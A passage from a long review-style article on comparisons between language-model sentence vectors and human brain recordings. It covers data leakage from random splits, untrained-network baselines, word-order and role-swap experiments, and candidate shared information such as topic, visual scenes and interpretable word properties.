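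The overlap makes the Pereira data a poor basis for deciding which features of language produce a match. Position and word rate also accounted for about 55% of what GloVe explained and over 80% of what a model of sentence structure explained.

### Networks with random weights

Schrimpf and colleagues also tested their models before any training. Untrained GPT2-XL reached about 51% of the noise ceiling, averaged over the three datasets, and the scores of untrained models correlated with those of trained ones at 0.74. They concluded that the transformer architecture contributes to the match, and speculated that evolution might likewise have given human cortex a structure that makes language easy to learn.

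A network with random weights still represents each word with the same random vector every time, and it tends to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. The regression then finds the combination of outputs that best fits the brain data. Only the regression is trained, but that is enough to pick up length or position.

The 2021 procedure probably helped untrained networks in another way. The models received the earlier sentences of a passage along with the current one (and by mistake, according to Hadidi and colleagues, sentences from other passages on the topic). The inputs for neighbouring sentences therefore overlapped heavily, so even a random network could give those sentences similar vectors and benefit from leakage. This would explain why random word vectors without context scored below 15% in the 2021 study, although they had just as many dimensions.

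With leakage removed, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in each dataset. Adding the untrained network to them did not significantly improve the predictions for any voxel, electrode or region. The scores of untrained networks on these recordings are therefore not evidence that transformers are built like the brain.

Schrimpf and colleagues had checked their results for untrained models with RSA, which involves no fitting and so avoids leakage between training and test data, but RSA can pick up the same confound. Neighbouring sentences have similar scans because of shared fluctuations and similar vectors because they share a topic, so the two tables of distances agree. In vision research, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* used simulations to show that two systems can classify images in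 quite different ways and still have a high RSA score if the image set contains confounds.

Untrained networks provide a baseline for measuring what training adds. For *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Iñigo Parra trained 25 small GPT-2 networks from scratch, five on simple English stories and twenty on computer code in four forms, and compared them with networks with random weights. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured responses, averaged over all layers.

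| Recordings | Random weights | Trained on code | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, experiment 3 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 unconnected sentences (fMRI) | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 |
| Spoken stories | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 |
| Electrode recordings | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

Networks trained on English clearly beat those trained on code on the first two datasets. Every English-trained network also beat every random one there, but Parra tested only three random networks, too few for this difference to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. On the other two datasets, English training had no significant advantage over code. Even where English training helped, an untrained network reached about half of the English-trained score on the Pereira sentences and more than four fifths of it on the unconnected sentences. A positive score alone is therefore weak evidence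 of shared content, and the increase over a matched untrained network is more informative.

### How far the criticism extends

Random splits are less common in the field as a whole than in studies of these three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 encoding studies that used other recordings and found only one with random splits. They also note that studies with more data and longer, more engaging stories often find that models that predict words better also match the brain better. Their conclusions cover only the three datasets from 2021.

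The criticism may also be slightly overstated for those datasets. With so few sentences per reader, a regression on the thousands of numbers in a large language model's vectors is more likely to overfit than one on a handful of simple features, which puts the large models at a disadvantage. GPT2-XL still predicted the Pereira data significantly better than position, word rate and GloVe combined for two of the three ways of extracting its vectors, so these features leave a small part of the match unexplained.

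Researchers have started to change how they split their data. In 2024, AlKhamissi and others used random splits to study how well untrained networks match the brain, but the 2025 study of Pythia models held out whole topics or stories. Larger story datasets still show a match. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* reports that transformers significantly predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. However, neither word predictability nor the intrinsic dimensionality of the vectors explained which layers matched best, so the study concludes that the match is robust but not very informative about shared computation.

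*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reanalyzes electrode and MEG recordings and reaches a much more negative conclusion. A model's vectors had to outperform several controls, including the same vectors shifted in time, which keep their slow variation but no longer line up with the words. None of the 414 comparisons passed, but only 35 had shown a positive correlation before the controls were applied. Because the vectors mostly failed to predict brain activity to begin with, the result is weak evidence against models that do predict it. The method can detect a match, since it detected an artificial signal that Jia planted in the data.

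### Can a confound shared by all models produce a ranking?

A confound can change the ranking of models as well as raise their scores, because some models capture it better than others. Suppose model A explains 2.0% of the brain's response through the content of the sentences and model B explains 2.5%. A shared fluctuation within passages makes up another 4% of the response, and random splits let A capture half of it and B a quarter. A then scores 4.0% and B only 3.5%, although B is the better model of the content.

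There are many reasons models can differ in how well they capture a confound. GPT-2, unlike GloVe, has position vectors. Encoders vary in how closely they place sentences on the same subject. Vector size can also affect how easily a regression exploits a confound. Several models can even score the same if they capture the confound equally well and the test is too coarse to detect their other differences.

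The earlier comparisons are not all equally exposed to leakage.

| Comparison | Division of the data | Exposure to leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | training on single words, testing on sentences | none |
| Gauthier and Ivanova | not stated | possible |
| Sun and colleagues, 2019 | whole passages | none |
| Gauthier and Levy | eight parts, with no mention of passages | likely |
| Schrimpf and colleagues | random | confirmed |
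| Oota and colleagues, Pereira data | random | confirmed |
| Aw and colleagues | random | confirmed |
| Balabin and colleagues | each passage treated as one item | little |
| Antonello and Huth | continuous blocks | none |
| AlKhamissi | whole topics or stories | none |

Aw and colleagues reported small gains from instruction tuning, and Oota and colleagues ranked tuning tasks. Both results need retesting with passage-wise splits. Hadidi and colleagues recommend such a check for any reported link between a model's abilities and its brain score.

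Leakage could also have contributed to Gauthier and Levy's most surprising result, that training BERT on scrambled paragraphs improved decoding. The scan of a test sentence resembles the scans of its neighbours, so the decoder predicts a vector close to the neighbours' vectors. That prediction is good only if the encoder places sentences from one passage close together. Training on scrambled paragraphs probably has this effect, because it rewards BERT for recognising the subject of a text. All the copies of BERT had the same architecture, but leakage could still have affected their scores differently, because tuning can change how closely the vectors of related sentences cluster.

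Splitting by passage doesn't remove sentence length and position as confounds, but they should matter less for the early sentence encoders than for GPT-2. InferSent and Skip-Thought received each sentence alone, so their vectors could reflect its position in the passage only through its content. Length also seems to have mattered little when Pereira and colleagues decoded averaged word vectors.

Leakage is unlikely to explain the best scores in the 2018 comparison of seven models. A decoder that always recognised the right passage from shared fluctuations would rank that passage's four sentences first, giving a mean rank of 1.5, while the best models reached about 100. The original decoder of Pereira and colleagues, which could not benefit from leakage, did slightly better than those models on the same 384 sentences. Sun and colleagues also decoded InferSent, GenSen and Skip-Thought well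 with whole passages held out. But they did not include the caption and sentiment networks, so the gap between transfer-trained and narrow models, on which premise 1 depends, has not been checked in the same way.

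## Word meaning, sentence structure and the source of the match

A small match between sentence vectors and brain activity remains after removing the effects of timing, length and position. This match could come from the words in a sentence or from how they combine. "The car ran over the cat" and "the cat ran over the car" contain the same words, so their bag-of-words vectors are identical. Only a model that represents sentence structure, including who did what to whom, can distinguish them.

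A reader given only the words "car", "cat" and "ran over" could guess that the car ran over the cat, because cats don't run over cars. Given "nurse", "doctor" and "thanked", the reader couldn't tell who thanked whom. In many ordinary sentences, as in the one about the car, the words and general knowledge settle most of the meaning, and word order adds little. Researchers who test such sentences may conclude that structure hardly matters, even if the brain represents it well.

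### Evidence for more than single words

Anderson, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Deep artificial neural networks reveal a distributed cortical network encoding propositional sentence-level meaning*, scanned 14 people as they read 240 sentences. They used encoding, predicting each voxel's response from several kinds of sentence vector. InferSent predicted some activity that neither bag-of-words vectors nor vectors that combine words by grammatical rules predicted. This advantage appeared across a widely distributed network, so they concluded that many regions represent the meaning of a sentence as a whole.

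In the 2018 decoding comparison, by contrast, InferSent and averaged GloVe vectors had tied. InferSent takes GloVe vectors as input, so anything it adds must come from how it combines them. It could add something without representing who did what, because it can give informative words more weight than uninformative ones and its vectors are much longer than GloVe's.

Toneva, Mitchell and Wehbe (2022), in *Combining computational controls with natural text reveals aspects of meaning composition*, tried to isolate the meaning that goes beyond single words. They took a network's vector c for a stretch of text and used a linear regression to predict it from the vectors of the individual words. They then kept only what the regression could not predict:

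residual = c − ĉ

This residual predicted fMRI activity in people reading a Harry Potter chapter, including activity in temporal areas that also process the meanings of single words. It did not detectably predict MEG recordings. Toneva and colleagues suggest that the brain may maintain combined meaning through a mechanism that MEG doesn't pick up.

The residual still reflects more than sentence structure. A network's vector for "mouse" depends on whether the text is about computers or cheese, and a linear regression on separate word vectors can't fully reproduce that difference. The residual can therefore predict brain activity by encoding the right sense of a word, even if it doesn't encode who did what.

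### Changing the text that the model receives

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of a sentence an artificial neural network (ANN) needs to predict the brain's response. The researchers used GPT2-XL and scans of the language networks of ten readers in the Pereira data. The readers saw only the original sentences, while GPT2-XL also received altered versions. The researchers fitted a regression to GPT2-XL's vectors for the intact sentences, then used the vector of an altered sentence to predict the brain's response to the original. If the predictions stay accurate, they don't depend on whatever the alteration removed.

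| Text given to GPT2-XL | Correlation with the brain's response | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 0.35 | – |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| Three, five or seven swaps | 0.29 | 17% |
| Related words moved apart, two methods | 0.30 and 0.28 | 16% and 20% |
| Word order reversed | 0.27 | 24% |
| Content words only | 0.28 | 20% |
| Nouns only | 0.21 | 42% |
| Function words only | 0.06 | 83% |
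| Paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 | 13% |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |
| A random sentence | 0.01 | 98% |
| Random words | 0.03 | about 90% |

One of the sentences explains why beekeepers should conserve plants that produce pollen. Its nouns alone, "it beekeeper's interest plants pollen", still give a good idea of the subject, while its function words, "in every to that", could come from almost any text. Random nouns, as many as the original sentence had, scored only 0.04, so the brevity of the function-word fragment doesn't explain its low score.

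The results for word order are more surprising. Swapping neighbours keeps most related words close together, and Kauf and colleagues checked this with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Mutual information between two words is high when they occur near each other more often than expected from their separate frequencies. In an earlier fMRI study, Mollica and colleagues found that the language network responds as strongly to scrambled sentences as to intact ones, provided that neighbouring words still have high mutual information. Kauf and colleagues therefore also scrambled sentences in two ways that moved related words apart. These changes lowered the score by about as much as the ordinary swaps did.

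People also rely on plausibility when word order misleads them. Kauf and colleagues cite research showing that readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" usually take it to mean that the daughter got the candle. Their main conclusion is that the match depends mostly on the meanings of content words. This also fits Gauthier and Levy's finding that training BERT on scrambled text improved decoding.

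#### Limits of the manipulations

A small drop in score can mean that the brain's response contains little information about word order, or that GPT2-XL's vector for a sentence changes little when the word order changes. In the network's last layer, the vector of a sentence with one swap still correlated at 0.95 with that of the original. Across all layers and alterations, the more similar an altered sentence's vector was to the original's, the better it predicted the brain's response (r = 0.72). Kauf and colleagues also raise the possibility that GPT-2 partly reconstructs the original order from the scrambled words.

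They also fitted new regressions to the altered sentences, to check whether scores had fallen only because the original regression had been fitted only to intact ones. The pattern across alterations was similar, but random word lists now scored surprisingly high when GPT2-XL also received the preceding text. Lists from the same passage shared part of that text, so their vectors could identify the passage even though the listed words were unrelated to it.

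This is the leakage problem again, because the main analysis split sentences at random. Leakage also makes it hard to interpret the equal scores for paraphrases and for other sentences from the same passage. A paraphrase keeps the original's meaning, while another sentence from the passage shares only its subject. Since both score 0.31, the scores may mostly reflect which passage a sentence came from. The substitution was also incomplete, because test sets often contained only one sentence from a passage. About 54% of the sentences in the same-passage condition therefore kept their own vectors. A different split reduced this to 17% without changing the main pattern.

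When Kauf and colleagues held out whole passages, the score for intact sentences fell from 0.35 to about 0.10. They could not tell how much of the fall came from removing the similarity between scans taken close together and how much came from predicting responses to unfamiliar topics. To separate the two effects, they propose recording responses to varied sentences in random order.

### Training on content words or grammar alone

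Kauf and colleagues altered the text given to a network that had learned from normal English. Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models*, instead removed information from the training text, so that the network could never learn it. They prepared three versions of a large collection of English novels:

- the full text
- the content words alone
- a grammatical code for each word and punctuation mark, giving its part of speech, features such as tense or number, and how many phrases end there

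They trained a GloVe model and a small GPT-2 on each version. GPT-2 normally receives the position of every word, which would have let it recover some grammar from the content words. For the content-word version, they changed the network so that it could use how close words were to each other but not their positions in the text. All the models had vectors of 768 numbers, so vector length can't explain differences between them.

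The brain data came from 51 people who listened to *The Little Prince* for about an hour and a half. Most areas involved in understanding language were sensitive to both word meaning and grammar, in different proportions. The areas best predicted by the content-word models and those best predicted by the grammar models were more clearly separated in the left hemisphere than in the right. The right hemisphere was sensitive to longer stretches of context than the left.

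Caucheteux, Gramfort and King had earlier isolated grammar in another way. According to Pasquiou and colleagues, the three averaged GPT-2's vectors over sentences with the same grammar but unrelated meanings, which left mostly the grammar. They too found that grammar and meaning engage a common, widely distributed set of brain areas.

So grammatical information predicts brain activity, although function words alone predicted almost nothing in the Pereira data. The grammatical codes are much richer than a few function words because they describe every word in the text. They also partly reflect pauses and word meaning, since phrases often end where a speaker pauses, and nouns and verbs tend to mean different kinds of things. A grammar model could therefore predict some of the brain's response to pauses or meaning.

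None of the restricted models can represent that the nurse thanked the doctor, because that requires linking particular words to particular roles. The grammar models represent the roles but not which words fill them, and the content-word models lack the word order that assigns the roles.

### Sentences built from the same words

*When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) reports the most direct test so far, using 108 sentences that differ in structure but share most of their words. The sentences form six sets of 18. Each set starts from a sentence such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". The others add an adjective, add details such as time and place, replace the subject, verb or object, or swap the nouns' roles. In one swapped version, the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

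Adding details changes many of the words but little of the meaning, while swapping roles does the opposite. The sets therefore separate similarity of wording from similarity of meaning, which are usually correlated in ordinary text.

Thirty people read each sentence four times in a 7-tesla scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most and can record smaller voxels. Each reader saw the sentences in a different random order, so related sentences were not systematically close together in time. This removes much of the leakage problem in the Pereira data.

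#### Four kinds of model

Fodor and colleagues used RSA because it can compare models that don't produce vectors. The first model averages word vectors. The second is a group of five transformers: Sentence-BERT, an OpenAI embedding model, DefSent, ERNIE 2.0 and AMRBart. The researchers calculated each transformer's correlation with the brain and then averaged the results.

The third model represents a sentence as a graph that links each event to its participants. The similarity of two sentences depends on how many triples their graphs share, such as one connecting "thank" to "nurse" as the person doing the thanking.

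The fourth is a hybrid that compares word vectors role by role. GPT-4 first assigns parts of each sentence to eight roles, including the verb, the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is acted on). The similarity of two sentences is then

similarity = Σᵣ wᵣsᵣ / Σᵣ wᵣ

where sᵣ is 0.5 plus the cosine similarity of the words in role r, or 0 if only one sentence has that role. The weight wᵣ is 3 for the verb, 2 for the main participants and 0.5 for details such as time and place.

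In the nurse and doctor example, if the cosine similarity of the two nouns' word vectors is 0.6, the agent and patient each score 1.1. The verb scores 1.5 because it is the same in both sentences. Counting only these three roles, the similarity of the sentences is (3 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.1 + 2 × 1.1) / 7, or about 1.27, compared with 1.5 for two identical sentences.

#### Results in the brain

Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with the language network. The transformers' correlations differed by less than 0.01 from those of the averaged words and the hybrid. The graph model's correlation was 0.043 higher than the hybrid's. In about 84% of the pairs, the two sentences come from different sets, and any model that recognises words can distinguish a sentence about a cameraman from one about something else.

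The results changed when the researchers used only the 918 pairs from the same set. The table also gives each model's correlation with other people's similarity judgments of the same pairs.

| Model | Language network | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Role-based hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Meaning graphs | 0.047 | 0.533 |

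The transformers did significantly better than averaged words and significantly worse than the hybrid, an order that Fodor and colleagues had predicted and publicly registered before the study. The hybrid and the graphs did not differ significantly.

The negative correlation for averaged words is partly a result of the design. Suppose a swapped pair has a word similarity of 0.95 and a pair with added details has a word similarity of 0.70. If the brain's responses are more alike for the second pair, averaged words rank the two pairs in the wrong order, and many such pairs produce a negative correlation. In these sets, similar wording is a misleading guide to similar brain responses, even though the average is not a bad model of word meaning.

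Every transformer tested except DefSent, including Sentence-BERT, had a negative correlation within the sets. Sentence-BERT was designed for transfer, but that evidently didn't make its distances sensitive enough to roles. The team tested InferSent, the encoder that did well for Anderson and colleagues, as an older reference point but left it out of the main comparison.

Models that compared only sentences' grammatical trees also had low correlations with the brain, because swapping the cameraman and the director in a sentence leaves its tree unchanged. The successful models connect each word to its role in the sentence.

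#### Length and appearance

Long sentences produced similar brain responses regardless of their meaning. This could have produced some of the results, because sentences with added details are longer than the rest and share fewer words. The researchers had already controlled for the difference in length between two sentences. When they also controlled for the length of the shorter sentence, which is large only if both are long, the main results were qualitatively the same.

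The sentences' appearance is harder to rule out as a source of the match. If the match came only from understanding the sentences, it should be stronger in language areas than in visual ones. But within the sets, the graph model matched visual cortex best, and the hybrid did about equally well in all the regions examined. Fodor and colleagues therefore controlled for the similarity of responses in visual cortex, and the four models kept the same pattern. The transformers lost much more of their correlation than the hybrid and graph models did, so some of the transformers' match may come from superficial features such as length.

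Llama 3's third layer had done especially well across all pairs, but with the control, the best layer came much later and the whole network fell below the hybrid.

#### Results from people's ratings

For the ratings in the table, 486 people judged how similar pairs of sentences were, on a scale from 1 to 7, and they agreed closely with each other. Compared with these ratings, the transformers overestimated the similarity of swapped pairs and the hybrid slightly underestimated it. Across all pairs, the transformers matched people's ratings best of the four models.

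Fodor and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to rate each pair directly. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838 within the sets and 0.616 across all pairs, the highest correlations of any model in both cases.

However, people's ratings had almost no correlation with brain activity within the sets. If the brain's responses reflect what the sentences mean to a reader, they should correlate at least weakly with readers' judgements of meaning. Fodor and colleagues point out that the raters were different people doing a different task. They compared two sentences side by side, and seeing so many nearly identical pairs may have affected their judgements. This explanation is plausible, but the result still makes it less certain that the hybrid's small positive correlation comes from meaning.

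The researchers also acknowledge that their sentences were few and similar, and that they reduced each reading to one three-second window, although people build up the meaning of a sentence word by word. The results also depend on how similarity is measured, since the same graphs correlated much less with the brain data when the team compared them using another standard method.

The editors of eLife, which publishes papers together with their reviews, rate the finding as valuable and the evidence as solid, but add that the sentences are highly controlled and that some analyses could be more thorough. One reviewer asked for separate results for each type of pair, especially the swapped ones. The researchers declined because they needed to compare the types to see how a model represents meaning, and because splitting the data would leave too few pairs. The claim that swapped pairs cause the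 transformers' low scores therefore rests mainly on inspecting graphs of the similarities.

### How the sentences decide the result

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested different sentences. In the larger experiment in the Pereira data, fewer than 1% of sentence pairs come from the same passage, and even those differ in many of their words. A model can therefore lose all information about who did what and still predict most of the differences between the brain's responses. Kauf and colleagues acknowledge this and expect word order to matter more for sentences such as "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", in which readers can't infer the roles from plausibility.

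Because of the same limit, the 2018 tie between GloVe and InferSent does not show that the brain ignores sentence structure, or that InferSent represents structure no better than GloVe does.

The balance is reversed in the controlled sentences, where structure accounts for a far larger part of the differences in meaning because most pairs within a set share most of their words. The experiment offers evidence that the brain registers roles, but it does not show how much structure contributes to the brain's response in everyday reading, because such sentences are rare in ordinary text. According to Fodor and colleagues, earlier studies that swapped the subject and object of simple sentences also found that the temporal lobe is important for combining words.

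### What a vector contains and what its distances reflect

The type of comparison also matters. Suppose a sentence vector has 100 numbers of similar size, of which 95 depend on the words and 5 on who did what, and each number that differs between two sentences adds 1 to their squared distance. Two unrelated sentences differ in all 100 numbers, so their squared distance is 100. "The nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse" differ only in the last five, so their squared distance is 5 and they look nearly identical in RSA. The vector still distinguishes them perfectly, and a regression can give those five numbers large weights and ignore the rest.

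A model with a low RSA score may therefore still have information about structure. A reviewer of *When word order matters* raised this objection, and the researchers agreed. They claim only that transformers arrange sentences differently from the brain. GPT-4 identified the roles for the hybrid and matched people's ratings better than any other model, so at least one transformer can use sentence structure very well when the task requires it.

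This helps explain how InferSent could predict brain activity that bag-of-words vectors missed, even though the transformers did poorly on the controlled sentences. Anderson and colleagues used regression, while Fodor and colleagues used distances. But the advantage in regression may not come from roles. Fodor and colleagues suggest that transformers beat fixed word vectors in many encoding studies because they identify the intended meaning of ambiguous words.

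The original decoding comparison falls between the two methods, because its decoder was a regression but its score depended on the distances between predicted and true vectors. Information that makes up a small part of a vector has little effect on such a score, even if the scan contains it. For most encoders, the decoding results therefore mostly reflect word meaning and general subject, which contribute most to the distances between sentences.

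Regression on the controlled sentences would be a fairer test of whether these models contain the structural information that the brain uses. Researchers could fit the regression to five of the six sets and predict responses to the sixth. It could tell the swapped sentences in the sixth set apart only if the models' vectors represented roles similarly regardless of who fills them. With only 108 sentences, the regression might fail for lack of data, so a negative result would mean little unless the hybrid's role vectors succeeded on the same test.

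## What the models and the brain might share

For ordinary text, the match between sentence vectors and brain activity depends more on what a sentence is about than on who did what to whom, but exactly which information produces the match is still an open question. Gauthier and Ivanova found that each of their four best models could also predict the others' vectors fairly well. They therefore proposed that the models "share some underlying state also present in the subjects' brain images", but they did not identify this state. They wrote that neuroscientists learn from such results only that brain activity reflects a mechanism that solves something common to the models' tasks.

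The proposal requires that several models contain the same information, that the brain's response contain it too, and that the decoding scores come from this information. The 2018 data show that the models overlap with each other and that each overlaps with the brain, but they don't establish that the same information is shared in every case.

### Why matches between pairs are not enough

Suppose that sentences differ in topic (x), length (y) and concreteness (z), and that these three vary independently and on the same scale. Two models and a brain region each respond to two of them:

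model A = x + y

model B = y + z

brain region = z + x

Every pair correlates at 0.5 because its members share one of their two properties, but no property occurs in both models and the brain region. The models share only length, which is uncorrelated with the brain region. A researcher who found that the models predict each other and that the brain region predicts both might wrongly conclude that all three share a state.

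If A correlates with B at r and B correlates with the brain at s, then A is certain to correlate with the brain only if r² + s² is greater than 1. If s is 0.32, the noise ceiling for the Pereira data, r would have to be above about 0.95.

A better test uses one set of sentences to isolate what the models share, then checks whether this shared part alone predicts the brain's response to new sentences. In the example, the shared part would predict nothing, and the rest of each model would predict everything the full model did. Nobody has run this test on the seven models of 2018. Later studies have instead proposed what the shared information might be.

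### Topic

Topic is the simplest thing the models and the brain might share. Any encoder that places sentences about accordions far from sentences about piranhas will do well on most comparisons with brain data, whatever else its vectors contain.

Acunzo, Low and Fairhall (2022), in *Deep neural networks reveal topic-level representations of sentences*, built a model that represents little besides topic. They trained a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words into larger and larger chunks, to sort sentences from the Italian Wikipedia into 64 categories such as airports, politicians and musical artists. It picked the right category 70% of the time. They then scanned 24 Italian speakers reading 384 Wikipedia sentences and used RSA to compare the scans with the network's last layer and with averaged GloVe vectors.

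The topic network matched brain activity better than the averaged vectors did in the medial prefrontal cortex, the angular gyrus, the precuneus and the lateral anterior temporal lobe. Most of these areas belong to the default mode network rather than to the language network as researchers usually define it. The averaged vectors did not match brain activity better in any region.

Acunzo and colleagues also trained a simpler network on the same 64 categories. Its input was the average of a sentence's word vectors, so it had no access to word order. Its match with the brain still did not differ significantly from the first network's. Learning to recognise topics evidently mattered more than combining words in sequence.

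More surprisingly, a multilingual version of Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, a general-purpose encoder built for transfer, matched the brain no better than the topic network, and if anything slightly worse. After correction for multiple tests, it did not beat averaged word vectors in any region either. The topic network has only one narrow application, but sorting sentences into 64 kinds of encyclopedia article does cover a wide range of subjects, unlike labelling film reviews.

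Acunzo and colleagues gave the topic network an advantage by choosing sentences that formed clear clusters in its layers. The correlations were also tiny. In a check on one temporal region, averaged word vectors correlated with the scans at 0.0026, which was still statistically significant.

If models and brains shared only topic, a decoder would be only 50% accurate at telling apart two sentences from the same passage. Pereira and colleagues' original decoder reached 68%, and InferSent later reached 83% in a similar test. Some of this accuracy could come from finer divisions of topic, such as an instrument's history as opposed to its parts. But 64 broad categories can't capture those divisions, so broad topic is at most part of what models and brains share.

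### A few general dimensions

In 2021, Antonello and colleagues looked for what models have in common without deciding in advance what that would be. They studied 100 representations, most of them layers of language and translation models. They trained linear maps between representations on about 54,000 words of podcast stories. Then, on a story left out of training, they compared pairs of representations, each reduced to 20 numbers, by how well they predicted a third. They built a table from these comparisons, which gave the generality score that Antonello and Huth later compared with next-word prediction.

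For each target, a random walk moves between the competing representations, tending towards the winner of each pair. A representation's score for that target is the share of time the walk spends on it. The scores for all targets form a 100-by-100 table, and a representation's row and column together make up its transfer profile.

The researchers then placed representations with similar profiles close together on a map. The first two dimensions of the map accounted for 22% and 10% of the variation in the table, clearly more than any other dimension. Along the first dimension, a language model's layers run from simple word vectors at one end towards a representation of the next word at the other. Networks that label grammar or meaning lie near the middle layers of the language models.

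The same dimension also separates brain areas. Antonello and colleagues measured how well each of the 100 representations predicted activity in each voxel while five people listened to stories. Representations near the word-vector end worked best in the auditory cortex, and those near the other end worked best in the angular gyrus and precuneus. Broca's area, a classic language area in the frontal lobe, contained voxels of both kinds.

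They also tested whether a representation's transfer profile predicts its brain map, the pattern of brain areas where it does well. They held out two representations, fitted a regression to the other 98, and used it to match the two held-out profiles to the two held-out maps. Every representation was matched correctly in more than 90% of its pairings, where a pairing counted as correct if the matching worked for at least three of the five listeners. The test was easier than it sounds because the other 98 usually included neighbouring layers of the same networks.

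These dimensions can't be the shared state. Each point on the map stands for a whole representation, not a single sentence, so the map can show that a layer of GPT-2 resembles a layer of a translation model, but not what either layer records about a particular sentence. About two thirds of the variation also lies outside the first two dimensions. The result does suggest that models differ in a limited number of ways, and that those ways matter for the brain. If so, the profile of a new family of networks should predict its brain map, even when the regression was fitted without any layers from that family.

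### The scene that a sentence describes

A person who reads about an accordion may picture one. A language model cannot see, but it learns from text in which people describe what accordions look like and who plays them. Both might therefore represent what a sentence describes rather than its wording.

The main evidence comes from people looking at photographs rather than reading. In *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2022) used 7-tesla brain scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs and judged only whether they had seen each one before. The researchers used the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn captions written by other people into vectors. Across a wide network of brain areas, these vectors matched activity better than lists of the objects in the photographs did.

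For the published version, *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (2025), Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues switched to MPNet, a language model trained only on text and tuned to produce sentence vectors. Regression on the caption vectors predicted viewers' brain responses to new photographs almost as well as the viewers' responses agreed with each other. The researchers then gave the fitted regression invented sentences, such as one about a bearded man smiling at the camera and one about a beautiful landscape. The predicted activity differed in areas known to respond to people and to places.

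The vector of a full caption also matched the brain better than the average of its words encoded one at a time. It did better than vectors made only from the caption's verbs too and, outside the early visual areas, those made only from its nouns. The combination of words therefore matters, but their order hardly does. "Man", "horse" and "fence" suggest much the same scene in any order, and scrambled captions matched the brain about as well as the originals. The vectors of the scrambled and original captions correlated at 0.91.

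The amount of detail in a caption also matters. Bavaresco and colleagues compared six kinds of caption and found that those written by people, about 11 words long on average, predicted brain activity least well. Machine-written captions of about 28 to 37 words, which mention more visible features, predicted it best. They did only slightly worse than features that vision networks had extracted from the photographs.

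People organise pictures and descriptions in similar ways even when no model is involved. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people to arrange 100 photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, and to do the same with 100 captions (*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*). Averaged over people, the two sets of distances correlated at 0.78. Between individuals, the correlation was only 0.16. Both sets also predicted activity in much the same visual areas of eight other people, with peak correlations of 0.363 for photographs and 0.353 for captions. Everyone did both tasks, but the two sets of distances already agreed in the first session, before anyone had switched tasks.

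Captions still leave out part of what these areas respond to. In 2022, Doerig and colleagues trained a vision network to convert a photograph into the vector of its caption, and the network matched brain activity better than the caption vectors themselves. *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain* reports that, in electrical recordings from the scalp, vision networks best explained the early response to an image, while language models explained later parts of it.

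None of this shows that readers use the same information. However, all 12 encoders tested by Balabin and colleagues predicted activity in the vision network better than in the language network while people read about concrete objects, which suggests that they might. Simkova and colleagues also cite a study in which regressions fitted to brain activity during viewing could predict activity during language comprehension, and the reverse. If the match between models and the brain comes from the scenes that sentences describe, it should carry over between pictures and sentences in this way. It should also weaken for sentences that describe nothing visible, such as "the theory has few consequences", even when models represent them well.

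### Interpretable properties of words

The candidates so far describe the content of the shared information in rather broad terms. Kolling and Toneva (2026), in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*, used 65 specific properties, including colour, motion, harm, duration and how social something is. Four language models rated each content word in context on every property. Compared with the judgements of 921 participants, the ratings reached 75% to 81% of the agreement expected between people.

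Kolling and Toneva compared how well these ratings and the middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, a language model, predicted brain activity in seven people listening to stories. They used variance partitioning, as Feghhi and colleagues had done for sentence length and position, to separate the variance that both predictors explain from the variance that only one explains.

Across the whole brain, LLaMA's vectors of thousands of numbers explained 3.9% of the variance in the analysed voxels. The ratings, an interpretable list of 65 numbers per word, explained 2.8%, and the two together explained 3.9%. The shared part was therefore 2.8%, or 71% of what LLaMA explained. The ratings added only 0.07 percentage points to LLaMA's share, though they added something in all seven listeners.

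No single property accounts for the overlap. Removing one property at a time reduced the overlap by 3% at most, because related properties such as motion and speed can substitute for each other. Removing the 20 most important properties at once reduced it by 27%, more than the 17% sum of their separate effects. The ten most concrete properties, such as face, music and taste, shared more with LLaMA than the ten most abstract ones did, which fits the idea that the scenes sentences describe are part of the match.

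The shared 71% may not all concern meaning. Before fitting the regressions, Kolling and Toneva added up the ratings of all the words within each brain image, so the totals rise when a speaker uses more content words. LLaMA's vectors can carry the same information. Word rate accounted for much of the match in the 2021 recordings, and Kolling and Toneva did not include it as a separate predictor. Two of the four models that supplied the ratings also belong to the Llama family, which could inflate the overlap slightly. The 29% unique to LLaMA is also hard to interpret, because LLaMA received at least 256 preceding words as context while the ratings used only 10.

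"The surgeon's knife slipped" and "the climber's rope snapped" differ in topic, but both involve harm, fear, motion and the body. If models and brains share these properties rather than topic, the two sentences should produce more similar responses than "the surgeon's knife slipped" and "the surgeon's degree took years", which share a topic.

### A core common to several languages

If the information shared by the models and the brain concerns meaning, much of it should be the same in every language. For example, a nurse thanking a doctor is doing the same thing in French as in English. This proposal concerns how general the information is, so it is compatible with any of the proposals about its content.

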